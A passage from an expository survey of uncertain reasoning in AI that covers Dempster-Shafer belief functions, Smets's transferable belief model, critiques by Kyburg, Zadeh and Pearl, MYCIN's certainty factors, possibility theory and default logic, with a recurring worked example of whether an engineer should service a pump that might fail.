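$$\mathrm{Bel}(A) = \sum_{B \subseteq A} m(B) \qquad \mathrm{Pl}(A) = \sum_{B \cap A \neq \emptyset} m(B) = 1 - \mathrm{Bel}(\text{not } A)$$

Hepatitis has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1, while gallstones have a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.4. In *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, Zadeh (1986) explained the theory as a database search. Suppose 10 of 50 pump records show a failure, 35 show none and 5 are illegible. A search for failed pumps returns 10 records that certainly match and 5 that might, so "failed" has a belief of 0.2 (10/50) and a plausibility of 0.3 (15/50).

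*Dempster's rule* combines two independent items of evidence. It multiplies each mass from one by each mass from the other, and gives the product to whatever the two sets have in common. Some pairs of sets have nothing in common. The rule discards their products, whose total *k* measures the conflict, and scales up the rest:

$$m(C) = \frac{1}{1-k} \sum_{A \cap B = C} m_1(A)\, m_2(B) \qquad k = \sum_{A \cap B = \emptyset} m_1(A)\, m_2(B)$$

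Shafer traces a simple case of combining evidence to George Hooper, a seventeenth-century bishop. Two independent witnesses with reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6 report the same event. The chance that both are unreliable is $0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.12$, so the event gets a belief of 0.88. *Dempster's conditioning* is the case in which one item of evidence is certain, so every mass moves to the part of its set that is consistent with that evidence.

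### Ignorance without equal odds

Philippe Smets's *transferable belief model* is a detailed account of how a system that uses belief functions should reach decisions. *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model* (Smets, 2000) describes a murder case in which a witness of reliability 0.7 says that the killer is male. A Bayesian who starts with even odds gives "male" a probability of $0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.85$. Smets gives it a belief of 0.7 and leaves the other 0.3 on "male or female". He argues that the extra 0.15 would be justified only if the killer had been picked at random from a population that was half male. If the only male suspects are Phil and Tom, and Phil turns out to be innocent, the whole 0.7 transfers to Tom.

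Smets also argues that no probability function can express total ignorance. Suppose exactly one of three sentences, A, B and C, is true, and nothing else is known about them. By symmetry, each deserves the same degree of belief. But there is also no reason to believe "A or B" more or less than C. Both conditions hold only if the belief in all of these is 0, which is the result of assigning a mass of 1 to the whole set of three.

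Smets's version of Bayes' rule needs no prior, so a system can learn from this state of ignorance, which it cannot do from a credal set that contains every opinion. In the virus example from the first section, 90 per cent of carriers and 20 per cent of other people test positive. With no information about how common the virus is, a positive test gives "carrier" a belief of 0.78 and a plausibility of 0.98, after normalisation. Combining this result with the known figure of 60 per cent carriers yields 0.87, the same probability that Bayes' rule gives.

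However, the belief of 0.78 is not a lower limit on the probability that the person carries the virus. If only 1 per cent of people carry it, the probability after a positive test is about 0.04.

The transferable belief model has two levels, which differ from Kyburg's two corpora in that they hold numbers of different kinds, not statements accepted at different standards. At the *credal* level the system holds and combines its belief functions. When it must act, it moves to the *pignistic* level, named after the Latin for a wager, and turns its beliefs into one probability function so that it can compute expected utilities. Smets accepted the Bayesian arguments about coherent betting, but thought they applied only here. The conversion splits the mass on each set equally among its members:

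$$\mathrm{BetP}(x) = \sum_{A \ni x} \frac{m(A)}{|A|}$$

where $|A|$ is the number of possibilities in *A* and no mass lies on the empty set.

Smets's method therefore assigns equal odds at the last step, so its answer depends on how the possibilities are listed, as maximum entropy's does. The advantage of Smets's method is that the arbitrary split never enters the stored beliefs, so later evidence does not have to undo it.

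### Two reports on the pump

The 95 per cent interval for the pump's failure rate is [0.100, 0.337]. Taking the lower end as the belief that the pump fails and the upper end as the plausibility gives "fails" a mass of 0.100, "survives" 0.663 and "either" 0.237. The betting probability of failure is $0.100 + 0.237/2$, or about 0.22, so the engineer should service the pump at a price of 15 but not at 25. If the list of outcomes separates early failure from late failure, the betting probability rises to 0.26 and the engineer should service the pump at 25 too.

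Now suppose that a second plant sends its own records, which also show 10 failures among 50 comparable pumps. Dempster's rule combines the two reports as follows:

| | Fails 0.100 | Survives 0.663 | Either 0.237 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fails 0.100** | fails 0.010 | conflict 0.066 | fails 0.024 |
| **Survives 0.663** | conflict 0.066 | survives 0.440 | survives 0.157 |
| **Either 0.237** | fails 0.024 | survives 0.157 | either 0.056 |

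The conflict totals 0.133. Dividing the other entries by 0.867 gives "fails" about 0.066, "survives" 0.869 and "either" 0.065, so the interval for failure is about [0.07, 0.13]. The betting probability drops to 0.10, and the engineer should no longer service the pump even at 15. Yet pooling the samples gives 20 failures in 100, the same rate as before, with a 95 per cent interval of about [0.13, 0.29]. Combining ten such reports would push the plausibility of failure below 0.0001, even though one pump in five failed in each sample.

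The error would remain even if the interval had no width. If both plants knew that the failure rate was exactly 0.2, the rule would give this pump a failure probability of $0.04/(0.04 + 0.64)$, or about 0.06, instead of 0.2. The rule treats the reports as if they came from two witnesses who had each examined this pump and thought it would probably survive, in which case their agreement would justify more confidence. But the plants' records are about other pumps, and bear on this one only through the failure rate that both plants estimate. Whether this pump will be among the fifth that fail is a single uncertainty, and the calculation counts it twice.

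Shafer says that the rule applies only to independent bodies of evidence, whose uncertainties are distinct, and that the list of possibilities must be detailed enough to separate those uncertainties. In his burglary example, some evidence points to an insider and some to a tall burglar. If an insider could have used a stool, the list has to include whether there was one. For the pump, the list has to include the failure rate.

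Dempster's own statistical model does this. In it, every pump draws a random number between 0 and 1 and fails if its number is below the failure rate. After 10 failures among 50 pumps, the rate must lie between the tenth and eleventh smallest numbers. The number for the engineer's pump is equally likely to fall into any of the 51 gaps that the 50 numbers create. The pump must fail in 10 of these gaps, must survive in 40, and could do either in one. The interval is therefore [10/51, 11/51], or about [0.196, 0.216], and with both samples [20/101, 21/101], or about [0.198, 0.208]. The betting probability from the first sample, 0.206, equals the probability given by the Bayesian prior that adds half a failure and half a survival.

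The theory can therefore treat the pump correctly, but only after someone has modelled the sampling. Shafer himself, in a passage written with Srivastava and quoted in Pearl's *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990), said that statistical evidence was not the kind for which the formalism is simplest and most natural. Outside statistics it can be harder to tell whether two items of evidence are distinct, a concept that Smets admits is ill-defined. In his example, one colleague has combined the reports of witnesses 1 and 2, and another those of witnesses 2 and 3, so combining the colleagues' opinions counts witness 2 twice. The rule does not detect such double counting, and combining a report of reliability 0.7 with a copy of itself raises the belief to 0.91.

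### Kyburg's comparison with sets of probabilities

In *Bayesian and Non-Bayesian Evidential Updating* (1987), Kyburg asked what belief functions add to sets of probability functions. He proved that every belief function corresponds to a closed convex set of probability functions. The set contains every probability function obtained by dividing each mass among the members of its group, and a statement's belief is the lowest probability it receives from any function in the set.

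The converse fails, and he showed this with an example from Teddy Seidenfeld. An experimenter either tosses a fair coin twice or draws a coin from a bag and tosses that twice. The bag holds 40 per cent two-headed coins and 60 per cent two-tailed ones. Nobody knows the proportion *p* of occasions on which the experimenter uses the fair coin. Let *A* be heads on the first toss and *B* tails on the second:

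| Event | Probability | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | $0.4 + 0.1p$ | 0.4, at $p = 0$ |
| *B* | $0.6 - 0.1p$ | 0.5, at $p = 1$ |
| *A* or *B* | $1 - p/4$ | 0.75, at $p = 1$ |
| *A* and *B* | $p/4$ | 0, at $p = 0$ |

Any belief function must satisfy

$$\mathrm{Bel}(A \cup B) \geq \mathrm{Bel}(A) + \mathrm{Bel}(B) - \mathrm{Bel}(A \cap B)$$

because a mass that supports *A* or supports *B* also supports "*A* or *B*". Here that would require 0.75 to be at least $0.4 + 0.5 - 0 = 0.9$. The lowest values occur at different values of *p*, and no single assignment of masses reproduces them all.

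Kyburg also offered a proof that any convex set satisfying this inequality corresponds to a belief function, but an example that Pearl credits to Norman Dalkey shows that this is wrong. In the example, exactly one of three events must happen, and each has a probability of at most 1/2. Every pair of events then has a lower probability of 1/2, and every single event has a lower probability of 0. These numbers satisfy the two-event inequality, but a belief function would need a mass of 1/2 on each of the three pairs, for a total of 1.5, and masses must sum to 1. The full definition of a belief function also includes inequalities for three or more events, and the example violates the one for three.

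Kyburg's other main result concerns updating. If one starts from a belief function and the matching set of probabilities, and then learns *B*, Dempster's interval always lies inside the one from conditioning the set:

$$\min P(A \mid B) \leq \mathrm{Bel}(A \mid B) \leq \mathrm{Pl}(A \mid B) \leq \max P(A \mid B)$$

A simplified version of his urn shows how the narrowing happens. Ten per cent of the balls are white and unmagnetised, 20 per cent are white and magnetised, and 50 per cent are black. The remaining 20 per cent are either white and magnetised or black. If someone draws a white ball, the magnetised share of the white balls lies between 20/30 and 40/50, so conditioning each probability function in the set gives the interval [0.67, 0.80]. Dempster's rule moves the whole doubtful 20 per cent to "white and magnetised" and gives 0.80. In effect it keeps only the probability functions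 that made the evidence as likely as possible.

The difference can affect decisions. If a ticket that pays $1 for a magnetised ball costs 75 cents, Dempster's rule requires buying it, while the conditioned set permits either choice. Kyburg doubted that this extra decisiveness belonged in a rule about evidence rather than in a decision procedure. In his 1986 paper, he had written more bluntly that Shafer's updating "exaggerates the impact of evidence". He extended the result to uncertain evidence by showing that one can always replace uncertain evidence with a certain statement, such as that there seems to be a squirrel on the barn roof.

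He acknowledged one example in which Dempster's rule seems to give a sensible answer. If 70 per cent of soft berries and 60 per cent of red berries are good to eat, the set of probabilities allows any chance from 0 to 1 that a soft red berry is good. Dempster's rule gives $0.42/0.54$, or 0.78. Loui's formula for the Mets gave the same number for the same reason. Both are right if half of all berries are good and softness and redness are independent among good berries and among bad ones. An analyst with grounds for those assumptions can use them to narrow the set and get 0.78 by conditioning.

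A belief function can require far more numbers than a probability distribution. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 possible combinations of values, but a belief function can assign a mass to any of the $2^{1024}$ sets of those combinations, so practical systems assign mass to only a few sets.

### Two doctors who disagree

Zadeh's best-known criticism of Dempster's rule concerns the step that discards conflict. In his example, two doctors examine the same patient. One assigns a mass of 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, and the other assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both allow, so after discarding a conflict of 0.9999 the rule makes it certain, even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

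Smets's model does not normalise, so it leaves a mass of 0.9999 on the empty set, which indicates a problem with the sources or the list of diseases. *Zadeh Example*, a tutorial for the R package dst, follows a 2005 reply by Rolf Haenni, who argued that Zadeh modelled the situation wrongly. The tutorial assumes only that at least one doctor is right. "Meningitis or concussion" then gets a mass of 0.98, and the plausibility of a tumour falls to 0.02.

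A smaller change also works, which is to treat each doctor as 90 per cent reliable and put the other 10 per cent on the whole list of diagnoses. Dempster's rule then gives meningitis and concussion 0.47 each and the tumour 0.01. In Zadeh's version, each doctor gives zero probability to the other's preferred diagnosis, and a Bayesian who multiplied those numbers would reach the same absurd certainty that the patient has a tumour. The example is therefore more an argument against using zeros that nobody means than against the rule itself. But a program that reports only the normalised result hides the conflict that would have alerted its user.

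### Pearl's objections and the replies

Pearl interpreted belief as the probability that the evidence proves a statement, rather than the probability that the statement is true. Someone repairing a circuit wants to know how likely a component is to be faulty, and the probability that the evidence proves it faulty may be a poor guide to which part to replace.

He illustrated the consequences with three prisoners, one of whom, picked at random, will be executed. The jailer knows which one and says that prisoner 2 will live. If prisoner 1 is the condemned man, the jailer could have named either of the others, and nobody knows how he would choose. Conditioning the set of probabilities gives prisoner 1 a chance of execution in [0, 1/2]. Dempster's rule raises the belief that prisoner 1 will be executed from 1/3 to exactly 1/2, whether the jailer names prisoner 2 or prisoner 3.

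Pearl called this the "spoiled sandwich" effect because a belief ought to lie between the values it would take under two opposite assumptions. An agent that bets on such numbers would sell a ticket on prisoner 1's execution for 0.35 and buy it back for 0.49 after any answer.

His remaining objection was to the way belief-function systems encoded rules. Their builders usually represented "if *A* then *B*" as a mass on "not *A*, or *B*". Suppose that hepatitis leads to a complication with certainty 0.9 and cirrhosis with certainty 0.7, and that a patient has one or the other. Belief in the complication should be at least 0.7. With the usual encoding, however, the complication follows only if both rules hold, so its belief is $0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.63$. Splitting a disease into more subtypes, each with its own rule, lowers the figure further.

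Pearl's *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"* describes the replies of the theory's defenders. Shafer said that Dempster's rule should not be used on the prisoners puzzle, because it should not combine belief functions when more than one of them rests on a "permanent" relation, one that holds before any evidence arrives. Pearl found the distinction hard to define, and asked for a test that would forbid the rule in the puzzle without also forbidding it in practical systems. Smets replied that his model made no claim about underlying probabilities and so could not misrepresent them. That answers the charge of getting a probability wrong, but Smets's agent acts on betting probabilities, and those for the prisoners still move from 1/3 to 1/2. *The validity of Dempster-Shafer belief functions* accepts Pearl's argument under its assumptions, but questions whether a number's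 meaning must always be independent of the process that produced it.

Pearl did see a use for belief functions in translating what people say. Someone who is "50 per cent sure" that a pump is grinding usually means to support the idea, not to be neutral. Representing the remark as a mass of 0.5 on "grinding" and 0.5 on "either" doubles the odds of grinding. In the earlier pump network, this raises the probability of failure from 0.21 to 0.28, whereas treating the remark as a neutral "fifty-fifty" report left it unchanged. A Bayesian program can get the same answer from a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1 alone, so Pearl asked what purpose the rest of the belief-function theory served.

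### Sensors and neural networks

Belief functions have long been used in *sensor fusion*, the merging of readings from several instruments. A sensor that cannot tell red from green gives evidence for "red or green", and a mass on that pair records exactly what it detected. The instrument's design determines how its readings relate to colour, and the sensors' faults are often independent, so the conditions that Shafer and Pearl set for using the theory are easier to meet. The common danger is a shared cause of error, such as fog that degrades two cameras at once.

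Neural networks use the theory in *evidential deep learning*. An ordinary classifier outputs one probability per class. An evidential one outputs an amount of evidence $e_k \geq 0$ for each of *K* classes and converts the amounts into masses:

$$m(k) = \frac{e_k}{S} \qquad m(\text{all classes}) = \frac{K}{S} \qquad S = K + \sum_j e_j$$

An unfamiliar image should produce little evidence, and so a large mass on "all classes". In this line of research, *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (2025) builds credal sets around a small model's predictions.

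For the pump, the formula turns evidence of 10 for failure and 40 for survival into masses of 10/52 on failure, 40/52 on survival and 2/52 on the set of both. The resulting interval for the probability of failure, [0.19, 0.23], matches that of a credal set whose priors each count for at most two imaginary cases. The betting probability of failure is 11/52, the same as with a flat prior. The 10 and the 40 are counts of real machines, but a network's evidence is a learned output, not a count, so how well its mass on "all classes" measures ignorance depends on its training.

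## Certainty factors, possibility, default rules and arguments

MYCIN's builders developed their method of handling uncertainty by writing rules with doctors. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter of the team's 1984 book on the program, reports that the doctors kept using words such as "suggests" when they explained their inferences. The program therefore needed a number for the strength of each rule and a way to combine rules that pointed to the same conclusion. Several years after MYCIN was working, its builders found that parts of their method were special cases of Shafer's theory.

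One MYCIN rule supports the genus *Bacteroides* with a strength of 0.6 if the organism is rod-shaped, grows without oxygen and is gram-negative, meaning that it does not hold a standard laboratory stain. This strength is a *certainty factor*, a number from −1 to 1 that raises belief in the conclusion if positive and lowers it if negative. If the findings are uncertain, MYCIN multiplies the rule's factor by the lowest factor among the findings. Findings with factors of 1, 0.9 and 0.8 would give *Bacteroides* a factor of $0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$.

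When two rules support the same conclusion, the program combines them with the formula

$$CF = CF_1 + CF_2\,(1 - CF_1)$$

so a second rule with a factor of 0.5 would raise 0.6 to 0.8. Hooper's calculation for two independent witnesses follows the same formula.

The builders began with probabilities and gave them up for practical reasons. A sounder method would have required experts to supply at least two numbers per rule, and the team preferred to ask for one. The doctors would also agree that a finding supported an organism's presence to degree 0.7, but not that it supported its absence to degree 0.3, as probability theory requires. When the philosopher Patrick Suppes asked whether the team was modelling how doctors think or how they ought to think, the answer was neither, because the team wanted a program that made good decisions.

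### How well MYCIN did, and why

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested this directly. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult cases of meningitis. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each recommended drugs for every case, using only what was known before treatment began. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all the prescriptions without knowing that a program had written some of them.

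The evaluators judged 65 per cent of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5 per cent for the five Stanford specialists and 30 per cent for the student. MYCIN received 52 acceptable ratings out of 80, and the best specialist received 50. With a gap this small, ten cases cannot show that MYCIN was better than the specialists, but they do suggest that it was about as good.

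The certainty factors may have had little to do with this. In 1979 William Clancey and Gregory Cooper reran the same ten cases after rounding every factor to a coarser scale:

| Factors rounded to the nearest | Cases with a changed list of organisms | Cases with changed drugs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.33 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 3 |

One drug often works against many organisms, so MYCIN could get its list of organisms wrong and still recommend the right treatment. Most conclusions also depended on a single rule, so the combining formula had little effect. Barclay Adams of Massachusetts General Hospital had shown in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* (1976) that much of the certainty factor model follows from probability theory plus assumptions of independence. MYCIN's builders accepted that the model's flaws could matter more in other fields.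 They wrote that if MYCIN had been required to name the single most likely organism, there would have been reason to doubt its choice.

MYCIN ranked the organisms by their certainty factors, cut the list at the largest gap, and looked for drugs that would cover the organisms above the cut. It did not explicitly weigh the harm a wrong decision could do, because the doctors had already allowed for some of that harm in the rules. *Pseudomonas* infections in burned patients are often fatal and resist most common antibiotics, so the rules gave that organism extra weight. A program that used the resulting factor as a probability in an expected-utility calculation would count the danger of *Pseudomonas* twice. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* says that a factor could also reflect its author's doubts about the rule.

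The formula also had odd effects. Three rules with a factor of 0.5, one for each of three findings, give a combined factor of 0.875 when all three findings are present, but a single rule whose condition is "any of the three findings" gives 0.5. Early versions of the program subtracted the total evidence against a conclusion from the total in its favour. If eight or nine rules had raised a conclusion to 0.999, one contrary rule with a factor of 0.8 would reduce it to 0.199, and MYCIN treated anything up to 0.2 as unknown. From about 1977 the program divided the difference by one minus the smaller of the two strengths, which gives more than 0.99 in this case.

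### What a certainty factor means

Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan, who devised the model, had defined a positive factor as the fraction of the distance from a conclusion's probability to 1 that the evidence covers, and a negative factor as the fraction of the distance to 0. Heckerman showed that under this definition the result depends on the order of the evidence. Suppose a disease has a probability of 0.4, one finding has a factor of 0.7 and another has a factor of −0.5. Applying the positive factor first raises the probability to 0.82, and the negative factor then lowers it to 0.41. In the other order, the probability falls to 0.20 and then rises to 0.76.

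Heckerman kept the builders' requirements, which included indifference to order, and replaced their definition. Let λ be the probability of the evidence if the conclusion is true, divided by its probability if the conclusion is false. For evidence in favour of the conclusion, he set

$$CF = \frac{\lambda - 1}{\lambda}$$

A λ of 2 then gives a factor of 0.5, and a λ of 10 gives 0.9. Bayes' rule multiplies the ratios of independent findings, so these two together have a λ of 20 and a factor of 0.95. MYCIN's formula also gives 0.95.

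In the earlier pump network, grinding is eight times as probable with a worn bearing as with a good one, so it gives a certainty factor of 0.875 for wear. A worn bearing gives a factor of about 0.90 for failure. MYCIN multiplies factors along a chain, so grinding would support failure with a factor of 0.78. The exact calculation gives 0.77.

But neither number is the probability of failure, which was 0.53 in the network after the noise. A certainty factor measures how much the evidence changes a belief, but a decision also depends on the probability before the evidence. An engineer who mistook 0.77 for a probability would pay up to 77 units for a service worth 53. MYCIN's builders justified leaving out prior probabilities by arguing that, with many possible organisms, all the priors are small. They later conceded that the program used the same method for yes-or-no questions, where one of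 the answers must have a prior of at least 0.5.

Heckerman's interpretation requires the rules to form a tree and the findings to be independent both when the conclusion is true and when it is false. Independence when the conclusion is false is very hard to satisfy if there are more than two possible diseases. Suppose the conclusion is that a patient has disease A, and that disease B usually produces two findings while disease C usually produces neither. Even if the findings are independent among patients with B and among patients with C, one finding makes the other more likely among all patients without A, because it suggests B. The simple Bayesian programs that MYCIN was supposed to improve on needed independence only within each disease. Heckerman (1985), in *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, the version of his paper listed for the first uncertainty workshop,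 stressed that the model's assumptions rarely hold in practice.

The rules also cannot take account of how a belief arose. *The Certainty-Factor Model* (Heckerman, 2016), an overview written long before it went online, gives the example of Mr. Holmes, whose neighbours telephone to say that his burglar alarm is ringing. Under one rule, an alarm is strong evidence of a burglary. Holmes then hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake, which can set off the alarm. Under a second rule, the earthquake raises belief in the alarm, and the first rule then raises belief in a burglary, although the earthquake ought to make a burglary less likely. Adding a rule that an earthquake counts against a burglary doesn't help, because it would also apply when nobody had reported an alarm.

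A Bayesian network handles the example with an arrow from each cause to the alarm. Shortliffe, who helped develop the certainty factor model, later concluded with Heckerman in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* that such networks overcome many of its limitations.

### Degrees of truth and degrees of possibility

MYCIN took the lowest certainty factor when a rule joined findings with "and", and the highest when it joined them with "or". Fuzzy logic combines its numbers in the same way, but they measure how far a description applies rather than how certain we are of it. Zadeh introduced fuzzy sets in 1965 for words without sharp boundaries, such as "tall". A man of 84 inches might belong to the set of tall men to degree 1, a man of 48 inches to degree 0, and others to degrees in between. We may know a man's height exactly and still say that he is tall to degree 0.5. Dubois and Prade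 compare confusing such degrees with uncertainty to saying that a bottle is half full because we don't know whether it is full or empty.

The combining rules make sense for degrees of truth but fail for uncertainty. If a pump has an even chance of failing, "it fails and it fails" has probability 0.5, and "it fails and it doesn't fail" has probability 0. Both join two statements that each have probability 0.5, so no formula that uses only those two numbers can give both results.

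Wise and Henrion showed that taking the minimum amounts to assuming that the two statements are as strongly correlated as possible. Suppose, for example, that a plant has a main pump and a backup, each with a failure probability of 0.2, and loses 1,000 units if both fail. The minimum rule gives an expected loss of 200. If the pumps fail independently, the expected loss is 40, so an engineer who uses the rule could spend far too much on preventing a double failure.

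*Possibility theory*, which Zadeh proposed in 1978 and Dubois and Prade developed, does represent uncertainty. Every possible state of the world gets a degree of possibility $\pi$, from 0 for an impossible state to 1 for a completely normal one. A statement's *possibility* is the highest degree among the states in which it is true, and its *necessity* measures how far its denial is ruled out:

$$\Pi(A) = \max_{\omega \in A} \pi(\omega) \qquad N(A) = 1 - \Pi(\text{not } A)$$

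Suppose a mechanic assigns a possibility of 1 to a bearing in good condition, 0.6 to a worn bearing and 0.2 to a cracked shaft, and expects either fault to make the pump fail within a month. Failure then has a possibility of 0.6 and a necessity of 0, while survival has a possibility of 1 and a necessity of 0.4. If the mechanic knew nothing about the pump, every outcome would have a possibility of 1 and a necessity of 0, no matter how finely the outcomes were divided.

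Numerical necessity is a belief function whose masses lie on nested sets. Here the masses are 0.4 on "sound", 0.4 on "sound or worn" and 0.2 on all three states. Smets's method gives a betting probability of failure of 1/3, so the engineer should pay 25 for the service. But many applications use degrees of possibility only to rank states from normal to surprising. Changing the possibility of "worn" from 0.6 to 0.3 keeps the same ranking but lowers the betting probability to 0.18, and the engineer should then leave the pump running. So a ranking alone is not enough to decide whether to buy the service at 25.

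### Keeping general knowledge apart from the case

Dubois and Prade wanted a reasoning system to separate general knowledge from evidence about the case, represent ignorance in a way that doesn't depend on how someone counts the possibilities, and be able to withdraw conclusions. They thought classical logic met only the second requirement and Bayesian networks met the other two.

Belief-function programs often failed to distinguish general knowledge from evidence. Suppose such a program gives a mass of 0.9 to the rule that birds fly and 0.9 to the rule that penguins do not, and then learns that Tweety is a penguin. Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.47 that Tweety flies and the same belief that it doesn't. The program treats the two rules as conflicting evidence about Tweety, when the penguin rule should override the bird rule.

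In possibility theory, a generalization constrains how states are ranked by possibility. "Birds fly" requires a flying bird to rank above a flightless one, and "penguins don't fly" requires a flightless penguin to rank above a flying one. Learning that Tweety is a penguin doesn't change this ranking. The system then considers only the states in which Tweety is a penguin, and the highest-ranked of those are flightless.

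### Conclusions without numbers

The logician Raymond Reiter published his *default logic* in 1980. A default has a condition, an assumption that must be consistent with the system's other beliefs, and a conclusion. For example, if something is a bird, and the system's beliefs don't rule out that it flies, the system may conclude that it flies. Classical logic has no good way to express this, because a rule that all birds except penguins fly gives no conclusion about a bird that might be a penguin, and nobody could complete the list of exceptions.

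A default also applies when irrelevant details are added. From "birds usually fly", a default system concludes that a red bird flies. Lower bounds on conditional probabilities don't support that conclusion. As Dubois and Prade note, even if at least 90 per cent of birds fly, the share of red birds that fly could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent unless we also assume that colour doesn't matter.

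Conflicts between defaults are harder to handle. Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. If Quakers are pacifists by default and Republicans by default are not, Reiter's logic allows two sets of beliefs, one in which Nixon is a pacifist and one in which he is not. The system can choose one set or believe only what both contain. The same conflict arises with Tweety the penguin if "birds fly" and "penguins don't fly" are both ordinary defaults, so someone has to write an exception for penguins into the rule about birds. Kyburg's frequency-based system needs no such exception.

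The main objection to defaults, made by Kyburg, is that they provide no odds. Suppose a default says that pumps with the warning sign normally last the month, because four out of five do. The engineer concludes that this pump will last, so there seems to be no reason to pay anything to service it. But the expected cost of failure is 20 units, so a service at 15 is worth buying. The default would give the same conclusion if a failure cost 10,000 units, or if only one pump in a thousand failed.

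One reply is that people often know that birds usually fly without knowing what proportion do, so any number would be invented. Another is to give the exceptions a rough size. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn ranked statements by how surprising they would be, and a rank of *n* can stand for a probability of about $\varepsilon^n$, where ε is very small. This connects default rules to probability, but only when exceptions are so rare that nearly any bet on the default would be a good one, which excludes a default that fails one time in five.

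### Reasons for and against

Paul Cohen, who worked on the problem in his 1983 doctoral thesis at Stanford, thought that numbers left out the information a program most needed. A factor of 0.6 might come from one good test or from several poor ones that disagree. He proposed storing *endorsements*, which are records of the reasons for believing or doubting a conclusion, such as a reliable source or a conflicting report. A program could then identify the doubt that kept it from accepting a conclusion and look for evidence to remove it. But somebody still had to write rules for comparing different kinds of endorsement, for example when one conclusion has a single reliable source and another has two doubtful ones.

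John Fox, who developed decision software for medicine in Britain, gave arguments a more formal structure. Each argument has a claim, the grounds for it, and a sign that shows whether the grounds support or oppose the claim. A program collects the arguments about each possible treatment and ranks the treatments, in the simplest version by counting arguments for and against. Fox was interested in decisions for which reliable probabilities were unavailable, and he wanted doctors to be able to inspect and dispute the reasons for a recommendation.

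The staff of Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to encode common-sense knowledge by hand, at first attached numerical certainties to their statements. But the program then treated a statement entered as 97 as more certain than another entered as 96, even if two people had entered them and neither had meant to compare them. Cyc's developers replaced the numbers with two labels, true without exception and true by default, and had the program compare arguments when its conclusions conflicted.

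MYCIN's developers had worried about the same thing. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reprints a 1976 e-mail in which Jan Aikins, a member of the team, doubted that medicine was exact enough to define certainty factors in ever smaller steps. Heckerman thought much of the trouble came from asking experts vague questions, such as how strongly a finding confirmed a disease. He suggested asking them instead what the disease's probability would be after the finding if it had been 1/2 before, which would at least put their answers on the same scale.

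Some of these methods are still in use, mainly where people write the knowledge by hand and want to check the reasoning. Fuzzy rules control household appliances and some trains. People use answer-set programming, which grew out of default logic, to solve scheduling and configuration problems. Fox's group developed PROforma, a language for writing clinical guidelines that a computer can run.

Language models have made arguments easier to produce. At a 2025 conference, Gabriel Freedman, Francesca Toni and colleagues at Imperial College London presented a system in which a language model writes arguments for and against a claim and assigns each one a strength. A fixed formula then computes the verdict, so a user can challenge an argument and see how the verdict changes.

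DF-QuAD, a common formula for such systems, combines the arguments on each side exactly as MYCIN combined positive rules, so it has the same weakness. Three arguments of strength 0.5 have a combined strength of 0.875 even if they are one argument in different words, and a language model can easily produce such rewordings.

### Kyburg's test

Kyburg set a looser condition on all these methods than Cheeseman did. He allowed a system to represent uncertainty without point probabilities, but required any results it used to make decisions to be compatible with such probabilities.

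Numerical possibility and necessity meet this condition because they are the upper and lower limits of a set of ordinary probability functions. Certainty factors meet it under Heckerman's definition if the independence assumptions hold and someone supplies the priors. Fuzzy degrees of truth are not measures of belief, so the condition does not apply to them in the same way. They can help describe an outcome, such as how badly a pump is damaged, while a probability describes how likely that outcome is.

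Arguments can meet the condition too, if their weights come from likelihood ratios. Suppose each argument for failure triples the odds that a pump will fail, and each argument against divides them by three. If the odds start at 1 to 4, two arguments for failure and one against bring them to 3 to 4, a probability of 0.43. Counting arguments for and against gives the right answer here because they are equally strong, provided they are also independent. If an argument on one side multiplied the odds by ten, the count would be misleading.

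Dubois and Prade answered differently, arguing that plausible reasoning is about what to believe, not how to act, and that degrees of belief need not equal betting rates. This is a good defence of default rules as an account of belief, but the engineer still has to decide whether to pay for the service. The default that such pumps normally last the month helps with that decision only when someone adds that 10 of the 50 failed.

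## Whether a system should accept uncertain conclusions as knowledge

The plant's records show 10 failures among 50 pumps, which supports the statement that between 10 and 34 per cent of such pumps fail. Kyburg's system adds that statement to its practical corpus and then reasons from it as a fact. A strict Bayesian program with a flat prior gives the statement a probability of about 0.97 and uses that probability in every later calculation. For Kyburg, accepting a statement means more than being willing to bet on it. The system uses the statement as a premise and also accepts what follows from it.

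Kyburg's case against the Bayesian program was that conditioning never makes a merely well-supported statement certain, so the program can have knowledge but can't acquire it. Bayesians answer that the program doesn't need certainty. If 30 of the next 50 pumps fail, the probability of the 10-to-34 range drops from 0.97 to about 0.1, and the program has nothing to retract. Kyburg granted that a system could in principle work like this, with no factual statement ever reaching a probability of 0 or 1, but he objected that people don't reason this way, in the sciences or elsewhere. Engineers take a material's strength as given, and physicists take it as given that a measurement is within its margin of error.

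Richard Jeffrey defended the opposite extreme, which he called radical probabilism. According to *A geo-logical solution to the lottery paradox, with applications to conditional logic* (Lin and Kelly, 2012), he wanted people to stop accepting uncertain statements and report probabilities instead. His updating rule treats evidence the same way, so a system can become more confident that a pump is grinding without becoming certain.

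Most Bayesian programs treat some uncertain claims as certain. When they condition on "the pump grinds", they give a probability of 1 to something a technician may have misheard, and they take the probabilities in their tables for granted. Kyburg pointed out that any judgement can be wrong, including a perceptual one, and that a table of frequencies is itself a conclusion somebody accepted from data. A Bayesian can add a node for mishearing and a distribution over each table entry, but at some point the designer stops and treats the structure of the network as given. Bayesians and advocates of acceptance therefore both take some uncertain things for granted, but they disagree about how many and about whether the system needs a rule for accepting them.

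### The lottery and the preface

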